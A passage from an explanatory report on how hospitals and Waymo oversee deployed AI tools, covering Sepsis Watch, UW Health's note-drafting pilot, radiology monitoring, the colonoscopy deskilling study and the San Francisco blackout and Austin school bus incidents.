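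Most of this is knowledge of the setting. Neither nurses nor physicians felt able to judge whether the model was valid, and when a physician asked why a patient had a red card, the nurse often couldn't say. Some came up with wrong explanations. One nurse thought the software searched records for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The developers changed their training and documentation after learning of such beliefs.

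The physicians had noticed some patterns in the model's alerts, however. One said that whenever they ordered blood cultures for a patient, a call from Sepsis Watch would follow about an hour later. The physician already suspected an infection when ordering the test, so the call added little. This is one person's impression, but it points to a fault that an accuracy score would tend to hide, because patients whose doctors suspect an infection are more likely to have sepsis. A model that reacts to the doctor's suspicion can therefore score well without telling the doctor anything new. The physicians also reported false alarms, and one recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call.

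Having a nurse between the model and the physician also caused delays. The model could flag a patient within the first hour, but nurses sometimes waited for more information in the chart before they felt confident enough to call. The wait used up some of the early warning, although it may also have spared physicians some false alarms.

The work was substantial for one tool in one department. During the six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. If reading a chart and making the call took 15 minutes per patient (an invented figure), the nurses would have spent more than five hours a day on it. That time would have covered only the individual warnings, and somebody else had to check the model itself.

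### The later history of Sepsis Watch

Duke used the interviews to reduce the burden. Nurses no longer had to call if the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. The hospital system also extended the tool to Duke Raleigh Hospital in June 2019 and introduced a new version at Duke Regional Hospital in June 2024.

The new version can send pages as well as show cards in an app. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025) reports 614 pages about 436 patient stays in the first 60 days at Duke Regional. Emergency department teams responded to 6.5 pages a day, and inpatient teams to 3.8. About 35% of the emergency patients who triggered a page had septicemia recorded as a diagnosis. The other pages weren't necessarily wrong, since diagnosis codes are imperfect and early treatment may prevent severe illness, but a physician would have disagreed with many of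 them.

The institute says that since 2018, compliance with the treatment bundle at Duke University Hospital has risen by 89%, and deaths relative to the expected number have fallen by 27%. These figures come from the developer and compare two periods, between which other aspects of sepsis care may have changed. Even if the program caused the improvement, the model may not have contributed to it. In *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of Elish and Watkins's report, Royer (2020) notes that they were unsure whether the alerts improved care or the nurses' calls simply kept sepsis on physicians' minds. One physician told Sandhu that half expecting the phone to ring made them more vigilant. To separate the two effects, a hospital would have to compare nurses who call with the model's help against nurses who call without it.

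### A template change at UW Health

In June 2024, UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, began trying out an "ambient" AI tool from the company Abridge that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits, which helped prepare for a randomized trial with 66 clinicians. Some of the researchers work for Abridge.

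A doctor's note has to support the diagnosis codes that the hospital bills for. UW Health's old note template automatically inserted every diagnosis entered during the visit, to remind doctors to document each one. When the hospital introduced the AI tool, the team simplified the template and left out the list, expecting the assessment and plan written by the AI to cover the diagnoses. Average coding accuracy fell from 79% to 35%. Some notes mentioned diagnoses missing from the visit's list. Others lacked support for a diagnosis on the list, so an insurer might refuse the claim. In others, a vague code had replaced a specific one.

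This fault, like those in Claude's servers and settings, was in the system around the model. The AI had not become worse at writing notes, and testing it on recorded conversations would have missed the fault.

UW Health held weekly reviews, but Afshar and colleagues say these were meant to find clinicians who seldom used the tool and to make better use of licenses. They say a manual review of 797 visits by 17 clinicians revealed the coding problem. The hospital's professional billing coders checked whether diagnoses and documentation matched. The team then restored the list of diagnoses as a self-updating block of text and gave clinicians further training. Accuracy returned to 80%.

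UW Health also had a statistical alarm, but it would not have caught the fault. Every two weeks, software analyzed a moving one-month window for changes in time spent on notes, work outside working hours, and use of the tool. Where possible, it used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues still waiting for it, so that a change affecting everybody would cancel out. The results for the four weeks around the template change were as follows.

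| Measure | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the AI tool | −6.8 percentage points | −18.5 to +4.8 |
| Work outside working hours | +0.33 hours a day | −1.18 to +1.89 |
| Time spent on notes | +0.43 hours a day | −0.05 to +0.91 |

All three intervals include zero, so none of the changes was statistically significant. The alarm's threshold was stricter than that because it allowed for the number of tests. If that number was 39 (three measures in each of 13 windows), a single result would have needed a p-value below about 0.0013 to trigger the alarm.

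More data might have confirmed that notes were taking longer, but would not have revealed that the codes were wrong. The people who chose the measures had expected workflow problems to slow clinicians down. When somebody did measure coding accuracy, it had fallen so far that a small sample would have been enough to detect the drop. For example, if accuracy is the share of notes that pass, a coder could read 30 notes and raise an alarm if 18 or fewer passed. At 79% accuracy, the chance of a false alarm would be about 1%, and at 35% the coder would almost certainly raise the alarm.

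The coders recorded 598 hours of review. If they spent all of that time on the 797 visits, each visit took about 45 minutes to review. At that rate, the 30,468 visits that UW Health later analyzed over three months would have required nearly 23,000 hours, or more than eleven people working full-time for a year. The team concluded that manual review could not continue at the trial's scale and built an automated coder with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

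Here, as with OpenAI's goblins, people find a fault and software then counts it. The automated coder works only on the ten most common diagnoses. When it assigned a code, it agreed with the professionals 88% of the time, but it found only 66% of the codes that they did. Its overall compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs, but correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It would be just as high if the software marked every note a point too low. Somebody who knows the billing rules still has to compare the two sets of scores from time to time, especially after a change to the template or the codes.

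### The bill for many tools

A Stanford audit of two models for fairness and reliability took 115 staff hours over eight to ten months. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, gave the figure in *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a KFF Health News article published in Scientific American.

The 115 hours of work are less alarming than the eight to ten months the audits took. One person could work that many hours in about three weeks, so most of the time must have gone to something other than auditing, perhaps waiting for data, approvals or busy colleagues. At about 58 hours per model, a hospital with 40 algorithms could audit each of them once a year with one or two full-time staff. If each algorithm needed as many hours as UW Health's coders spent on one tool, the hospital would need about 13 people. A big academic center could probably afford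 one or two auditors, but a small hospital might not be able to afford even that. Even with yearly audits, a model can fail a month after it passes.

An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System shows why the checks have to continue. It predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and reminds their oncologists to discuss treatment and end-of-life preferences with them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths. The oncologist Ravi Parikh, who led the study of this decline, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with patients who needed one, and that some of them may have had unnecessary chemotherapy as a result.

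A routine technical check revealed the decline. The oncologists using the tool were poorly placed to notice it, because they could see a mistaken prompt but not a missing one. The drop was also too small to stand out to any one of them. If 20 of an oncologist's patients die in a year, and the tool flags 43% of them instead of half, the oncologist gets one or two fewer prompts that year, which is less than the usual variation. As with the Allegheny screeners' overrides, only pooled figures would show the change. Parikh warned that many institutions were not routinely checking their algorithms.

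Robert Califf, then the commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went further, saying he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care. Duke and UW Health might disagree, but both have research institutes and large technical staffs. Shah questioned whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

The number of AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the FDA is growing quickly. It had reached 1,016 by December 2024, 777 of them for radiology, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025). By the end of 2025 it had passed 1,451, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026). These counts exclude algorithms that hospitals build for themselves.

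### How radiologists check their tools

Radiology has most of the approved products, so it should also have the most experience monitoring them. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, six in the United States and ten in Europe, between April and June 2024. Most of the AI projects they described had not yet reached full clinical use. Departments most often monitored the AI by manually comparing its results on old cases with the radiologist's report. Some also asked users to flag interesting disagreements or sent out surveys. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer.

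The radiologists complained mainly that they lacked the time and staff for the work. Colleagues didn't consistently record the AI's errors because doing so added to their workload, and some vendors couldn't offer a clear process for monitoring their own products. Patient records sometimes lacked the demographic details needed to check for bias.

These departments were probably more careful than most. The researchers sought radiologists who had experience with AI or were interested in it, and 16 of the 36 they approached took part. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. A 2022 survey cited by Chow and colleagues found that 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

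Published research gives hospitals few examples to follow. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of how clinical AI performs and how people oversee it after development. They included only 18 studies and reports, and not all of these involved a tool in live use. The direct evidence came mainly from rich countries and from radiology.

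It is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring a hospital's AI tools. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review written with poorer Chinese hospitals in mind, cites a study in which 21 experts were interviewed and described a "responsibility vacuum" where monitoring was fragmented, inconsistent and undervalued. Wang and Wang recommend that before a hospital expands its use of a tool, it should decide who will watch which measures, who has protected time and authority to respond, which budget will pay, and what result would trigger a change or a review of whether to stop.

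### Why a test from one hospital may not serve another

Hospitals can rely only partly on one another's tests of an algorithm, because the same software may perform differently at each hospital. Relying fully on a single hospital's test would save hospitals a great deal of work.

Some of the differences are technical. A new scanner or a changed scanning protocol can alter images in ways that a radiologist hardly notices but that affect a model's output. A hospital that switches laboratory providers may get results that no longer match the data its model was trained on. Google put a system for detecting diabetic eye disease into clinics in Thailand. It had 90% accuracy but rejected more than 20% of patients' images because of problems such as variable lighting. This was not really a medical problem, and someone familiar with those clinics might have foreseen it.

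Patients differ too. Chow and colleagues cite a review which found that most of the American patient groups used to train deep learning algorithms came from just three states: California, Massachusetts and New York. But a model can disappoint elsewhere even if it recognizes a disease equally well everywhere. Let $s$ be its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags), $c$ its specificity (the share of healthy patients it leaves alone), and $\pi$ the share of patients who have the disease. The chance that a flagged patient is really sick is

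$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

If a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, 68% of its warnings will be correct at a hospital where 20% of monitored patients develop sepsis. At a hospital where only 5% do, 31% will be correct. Most of the nurses' calls at the second hospital would be for false alarms, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same. Duke's emergency department is closer to the first hospital, since more than a fifth of the adults admitted through it develop sepsis by Duke's definition.

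That is a reason to test a model again in each new place. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 patient visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. That is far more data than most hospitals could assemble and analyze for every product they buy.

A local test also needs correct answers, or "ground truth". If a model predicts death within six months, nobody can score today's predictions for half a year. In radiology, the usual substitute is the radiologist's report, but the radiologist can be wrong, and may have seen the AI's result before writing it. If automation bias leads the radiologist to repeat the AI's mistake, the AI's result will count as correct. Some tools measure things that people can't easily measure themselves, so the report may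 contain nothing to compare with the tool's result.

Sandhu notes that there is no gold standard for diagnosing sepsis, so two hospitals can get different accuracy figures from the same model partly because they define the disease differently.

### Alarms, registries and networks

Statistical alarms can avoid some of the trouble with ground truth by tracking a tool's inputs or outputs instead. One approach comes from factories, where engineers set limits around a machine's normal variation and investigate when a measurement goes outside them. For example, if a chest X-ray tool reads 200 images a day and normally flags 10% of them, the daily count of flagged images will average 20, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a hospital might set its upper limit at 33. If a new scanner made the tool flag twice as many images, the alarm would probably go off on the first day.

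The alarm would not go off if the tool flagged the same number of images but the wrong ones. Chow and colleagues describe another method that might catch this, in which the hospital runs two similar models alongside the one in use and looks for cases where they disagree with it. The hospital doesn't need to know the correct answers, but it has to obtain and maintain three models to monitor one, and all three may share a weakness. Shah joked about "melting icebergs in order to have a model monitoring their model", and wondered how many more people that would take.

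Registries pool results from many hospitals. The American College of Radiology has launched one called Assess-AI to monitor the performance of imaging AI across the United States. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists also has a registry, but it is voluntary. When Chow and colleagues wrote, it recorded only where hospitals used AI, not how well it worked.

Pooling is especially useful when a fault affects every hospital. Suppose a vendor's update lowers a tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and each hospital sees five cancers a month. At one hospital, missed cancers would rise on average from one every two months to one a month, and the hospital might need a year to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. Across fifty hospitals, misses would rise from about 25 a month to about 50, far outside the normal variation, so a registry could detect the problem in the first month.

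If the fault affects only one of the fifty hospitals, because of its new scanner, average sensitivity across the registry falls by 0.2 percentage points. The registry can still compare hospitals, but it has data on only five cancers a month from the affected one. It could not have found the problem at UW Health unless it happened to collect data on coding accuracy. Registries can therefore take over much of the monitoring of the product, but each hospital still has to monitor its own scanners, templates and habits.

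Hospitals in a network can share experts as well as data. The radiologists in the interviews suggested regional imaging networks to support small hospitals. In August 2024, the Health AI Partnership, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation coordinates, began a year of free one-on-one guidance for five organizations. Four were community health centers, whose plans included AI for medical notes and eye screening. The fifth was WakeMed, a North Carolina hospital system that wanted to use a sepsis model from Epic, which makes its records software. Experts who have already introduced a sepsis tool can warn a newcomer about false alarms and annoyed physicians, but they won't know when shifts change at WakeMed or which of its physicians dislike being called.

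Wang and Wang add that sharing the monitoring may only move the work elsewhere. A regional platform could spare each hospital the expense of its own specialists, but someone has to fund the platform and decide who acts when it detects a problem. Researchers have rarely measured whether such platforms have the capacity for this work.

### Review that a hospital already pays for

Expert review need not add work if the hospital was already doing it. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, studied 27 junior doctors at the university eye clinic in Freiburg, Germany. A senior physician had to approve every discharge letter they wrote and could send it back for revision. The hospital introduced a language model, trained on about 80,000 of the clinic's old letters, that suggested sentence endings as the doctors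 typed. Senior physicians continued to read every letter.

Over about a year, the junior doctors wrote 15,615 letters. The 11 who kept using the AI increased their writing speed by 7.2 words a minute, compared with 2.6 for the 16 who didn't. The average number of reviews needed before approval, where 1 means a letter passed the first time, fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among the AI users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others. The difference between the two trends was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that AI had increased the burden of review.

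This is encouraging, but the study was not randomized. The doctors chose whether to use the AI, and 13 of the 16 in the comparison group had tried it and stopped. The AI users also started with more revisions, so they had more room to improve. A count of reviews doesn't show how long each one took or how many errors got through. Fewer letters would come back if the AI's suggestions made them more accurate, but the same would happen if the suggestions made wrong letters read more smoothly.

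The tool's design probably helped too. It offered a sentence at most, and the doctors accepted about 31% of its suggestions, so they still did most of the writing. Tools that draft the whole note may leave more to correct. At another hospital system, UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 word-level edits in the AI drafts of notes from 200 visits, according to Wang and Wang. Nobody measured how long those edits took, so that time can't be compared with the time the drafts saved.

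### Skill after exposure to AI

Plans for monitoring medical AI usually assume that clinicians could do the task without it. Bainbridge doubted this about the operators of automated plants, and a colonoscopy study raises the same doubt about experienced doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centers that began using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the centers did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

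Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. One explanation is that doctors who get used to AI marking polyps on the screen search less carefully when it is off.

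The study can't establish that explanation, because it compares two periods and has no centers that went without AI throughout. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The results with AI support this suspicion. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, compared with 28.4% of those examined without it before AI was introduced. Loss of skill alone wouldn't obviously explain lower detection with AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although it is long enough to change a habit.

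If the effect is real, it matters for monitoring because a doctor can reject a false mark on the screen but has to be searching independently to notice a polyp that the AI has missed. Centers that alternate between days with and without AI, as these did, give their doctors practice at searching independently and can track how well they do it. However, patients on the days without AI lose whatever benefit the tool provides.

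## Waymo: about 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles

Remote assistants at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, look at a car's situation only when its software requests help, unlike doctors who use AI in a colonoscopy, who still watch the whole examination. This lets about 70 people support thousands of cars, but the design failed in two ways in the winter of 2025–26. In San Francisco, too many cars requested help at once. In Austin, Texas, an assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

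### A person only when the car asks

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while the vehicle's software does the driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the job at the truck company Aurora to that of a dispatcher advising human drivers. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end.

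Waymo's assistants respond to requests from cars and do not watch any car continuously. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which the system assigns to a free assistant with the right certification. The assistant usually answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the advice. McNamara writes that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. A separate Event Response Team in the United States handles collisions, police and tow trucks.

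Waymo's assistants respond to specific questions, so they avoid the long, uneventful watching that Bainbridge warned about. But they have little chance to become familiar with a particular car or street, because the next request may come from another city. Waymo trains them for each type of request, partly on recordings of real events, and retrains them every six months. Their expertise is therefore mostly in answering the software's questions.

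According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026, including the Event Response Team. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per assistant, and drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty. Each assistant had fewer than 43 moving cars, because part of the fleet is always parked or charging. If cars in service averaged 15 miles an hour (an assumed figure), about 1,600 were driving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant.

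The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that passengers took about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. In February, the weekly total for all of Waymo's cities was a little over 400,000.

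With 70 assistants on duty, each would cover 57 vehicles in a fleet of 4,000 and 286 in a fleet of 20,000. To stay at 43 vehicles per assistant, Waymo would need about 93 assistants on duty now and 470 by the end of 2027. McNamara says software improvements have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, so Waymo may need fewer.

### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies that operate driverless vehicles. His office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, compares their answers. The table adds some details from the companies' letters.

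| Company | Where assistants work | One-way signal delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the assistant, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
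| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | No, except a 2 mph tool used only in training |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in, although an outsider would need that figure to judge whether there are enough assistants. Motional gave a partial answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. Its software evidently learned to handle these obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

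The senator's office was most critical of Waymo, because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driver's license. The office also objected to the longer signal delay from abroad. A delay of a quarter of a second matters a lot to someone steering a car remotely, but much less to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question. The wait for a free assistant can be far longer than the signal delay or the time it takes to answer.

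### How many requests 70 people can handle

If $c$ assistants are on duty and each request takes $s$ seconds, the team can handle

$$\frac{3600\,c}{s}$$

requests an hour. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the exact time each one takes, so the following values are assumptions. With 70 assistants and 30 seconds per request, the capacity is 8,400 requests an hour. If each of 3,000 cars asks once an hour, the assistants are busy 36% of the time.

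A shared pool works very well if requests are independent. On these figures, an average of 25 requests would be in progress at any moment, with a standard deviation of 5, so there would almost never be 70 at once. Even 40 assistants would usually be enough. Giving each assistant a fixed group of 43 cars would be much worse, although the ratio of cars to assistants is the same. More than a third of requests would then arrive while that group's assistant was busy with another car, even if most other assistants were free.

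The calculation changes when one event makes many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving where the traffic lights are out, and each needs a confirmation after every two minutes of driving. At 30 seconds per request, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If a car can't continue without an answer, only about 280 cars are moving at any time (140 a minute for two minutes each). The other 720 are stopped, for about five minutes at a time, even if every assistant works at the normal speed and gives the right answer. If unfamiliar scenes raise the time per request to a minute, about 860 cars are stopped.

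Waymo would need about 200 assistants to keep up in this example. Alternatively, it could keep 70 and have the cars ask for help at only one dark signal in five, which would cut demand to about 95 requests a minute. Real capacity is probably lower than the formula gives, because not every assistant is certified for every type of request. A surge in one city could also delay answers in others, because the cities share the same assistants.

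### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests a person's confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and had the cars park before returning to their depots in waves.

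On March 2, 2026, city supervisors held a hearing about the blackout. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is consistent with this, because it doesn't include how long cars waited before crossing or how many never crossed.

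Before Waymo explained the backlog, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considered whether wireless service had failed or the cars had rejected the advice they received. Smith also suspected poor handling of the queue, a weakness he had seen across the industry. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which they got answers mattered. A system that treats each car as independent could answer a car that can't move before the one blocking it.

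Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It had introduced these requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. It now gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. The capacity example suggests that this is more practical than keeping over a hundred extra people on duty for a rare event. But it also removes a human check, and Waymo has not said how often an assistant's answer had kept a car from making a mistake.

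A company can also run fewer cars. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and, according to its letter to Markey, will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. But this works best before a crisis, because cars already in traffic still have to get off the road.

At the hearing, Waymo apologized and said that it had adjusted the driving software, given emergency hotline dispatchers more training and begun to prioritize urgent problems. It would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. Waymo had also been slow to respond to emergency services and other city staff, in one case taking almost an hour.

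### Austin: a wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, the car acted on an answer from a remote assistant. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not regulate.

At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to do so. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a request for remote assistance that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past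 the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office raised the possibility that the assistant had no US license or was looking at outdated images because of a slow connection. The first is unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan. A delay could explain the answer only if the images were very old, since the car had been standing still in front of the bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not cover what the assistant could see.

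The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also asks for a fact rather than a decision. Someone deciding whether the car should go would have reason to look for children and consider the consequences of a mistake. Waiting unnecessarily for a bus delays the car by perhaps half a minute, but wrongly driving past one could kill a child. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, so an assistant who takes another ten seconds to be sure scores worse on handling time.

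The prompt quoted by the NTSB also didn't mention that Austin's school district had been complaining for two months about Waymo's cars repeatedly passing its buses. An employee who knew this would probably have treated a question about a school bus in Austin as a warning, but it's unclear whether the assistant in Michigan knew.

Waymo emphasizes that its software can reject bad advice, but this protection works better for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path, the software can check it for cyclists and other obstacles. The question about the bus's signals, however, was itself an extra check on the software's perception, so the software may have had little else to check the answer against.

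One assistant's "No" should not have been enough for the car to proceed, even if the assistant was reliable. Suppose the signals are active in 90% of the cases in which a car stops for a school bus and asks about them, and assistants answer correctly 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such requests, assistants would wrongly answer "No" to 45 of the 900 with active signals and correctly answer "No" to 95 of the other 100, so almost a third of the "No" answers would be wrong. With these invented figures, it would be safer for the car to stay where it is until a second person agrees or the bus drives away.

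### How the school district found the pattern

The January incident was one of a series the Austin school district had caught on video. The district began putting cameras on buses in 2016 to film drivers who pass them illegally. FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year* reported that the district would extend the cameras from about 300 buses to all 551.

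Software first picks out possible violations. Employees of BusPatrol, the company that runs the cameras, then discard the clips that don't seem to show an offense under Texas law. District police officers review the rest and mail a ticket to the car's owner if they agree. As with Waymo's own arrangement, people see only what software has selected. But the software that selects the clips is separate from the car's software, so an officer can see a clip of a violation even when the car's software was completely wrong about the bus.

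The district checked its camera footage for Waymo violations only after someone filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district found 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, 2025. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, assistant police chief Travis Pickford says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. They may have been used to it, because thousands of drivers pass the district's buses illegally each year.

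By January Waymo had 24 violations, out of more than 7,000 by all drivers. Pickford conceded in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that this might seem like a small number. But he pointed out that about 98% of people who got such a ticket in the first semester did not get a second one, whereas Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is a little unfair because Waymo's tickets come from a whole fleet, which meets far more buses than one person does. Still, a person can start driving more carefully after a ticket, while Waymo's cars will drive the same way until somebody at the company rewrites the software.

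### What Waymo's own checks had found

Waymo had noticed the fault too, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Field monitoring detected a car passing a bus on September 22, three days before the first of the 12 citations that Waymo connects with the fault. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Pickford argues that the company must have known about its cars' behavior because it paid each ticket on time (Texas Tribune, 2026), but the people who pay tickets may not be the ones who study faults.

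The district's cameras were more useful for showing that the software fix was incomplete. On November 5, Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers replied that five more violations had occurred since then. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

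Those five violations are weaker evidence than they seem in the letter, because Waymo installed the update gradually between November 5 and 17. The last of the 19 violations was on November 14, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. But the cameras recorded further violations in December and January, when every affected car had the update. By early March the total was 25, so there were only six violations in the nearly four months after November 14, compared with 19 in the three months before. The update probably helped, as Waymo says, but it did not solve the problem.

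It is unclear why the company's tests had not shown this. One possible reason is that a car's records can't include a signal the car never detected. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign in the Atlanta case were not visible to its car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. A camera on the bus films the approaching car even if the car's sensors can't detect the stop arm. Waymo later worked with the district to collect data on buses' light patterns, which suggests that the district had knowledge the company needed.

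Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most of the reports came from Austin because it has automated cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on somebody witnessing a violation. Other cities may therefore have had similar violations that nobody recorded. NHTSA also thought earlier incidents were likely when it opened its investigation in October 2025, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

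### When the software doesn't ask

The fault behind the autumn violations shows a more basic weakness of letting the software decide when to involve a person. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses. After an August 2025 change to how the software predicts other road users' behavior, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The recall report attributes this decision to the software and doesn't mention a request for help, which the software would have had no reason to send if its confidence was high.

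The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, described much the same behavior in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, saying that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. He could see the pattern without knowing anything about the software because he knew what a driver is supposed to do at a school bus.

A rough calculation shows that assistants can prevent few mistakes if the car rarely requests help. Let $a$ be the share of mistakes for which the software requests help before acting, and $q$ the chance that the assistant gives the right answer. Assistants then prevent a share $aq$ of the mistakes. If $a$ is 10% and $q$ is 95%, they prevent 9.5%. Raising $q$ to 100% would increase that only to 10%, while doubling $a$ to 20% would increase it to 19%. Better training for assistants would therefore do little to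 reduce the mistakes the software makes without requesting help, and hiring more assistants would not reduce them at all.

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involved hazards that a person would probably have recognized. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. In the other recall, NHTSA warned that cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Neither source describes what part remote assistants played, if any. But Waymo's planned repair for the second fault includes updating the software to detect when the car is in a construction zone, and a car that doesn't detect the zone is unlikely to request help from a remote assistant.

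Lowering the threshold for requesting help would bring more of these cases to a person, but it would also increase the number of requests, as the San Francisco blackout did. Developers of software agents face a similar tradeoff when deciding how often an agent should ask for approval. Waymo could partly avoid this tradeoff by having people review a random sample of drives afterwards, when a delay does no harm. Its regular audits of assistants' interactions cover only cases in which a car requested help.

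### Waymo's case and the investigations of 2026

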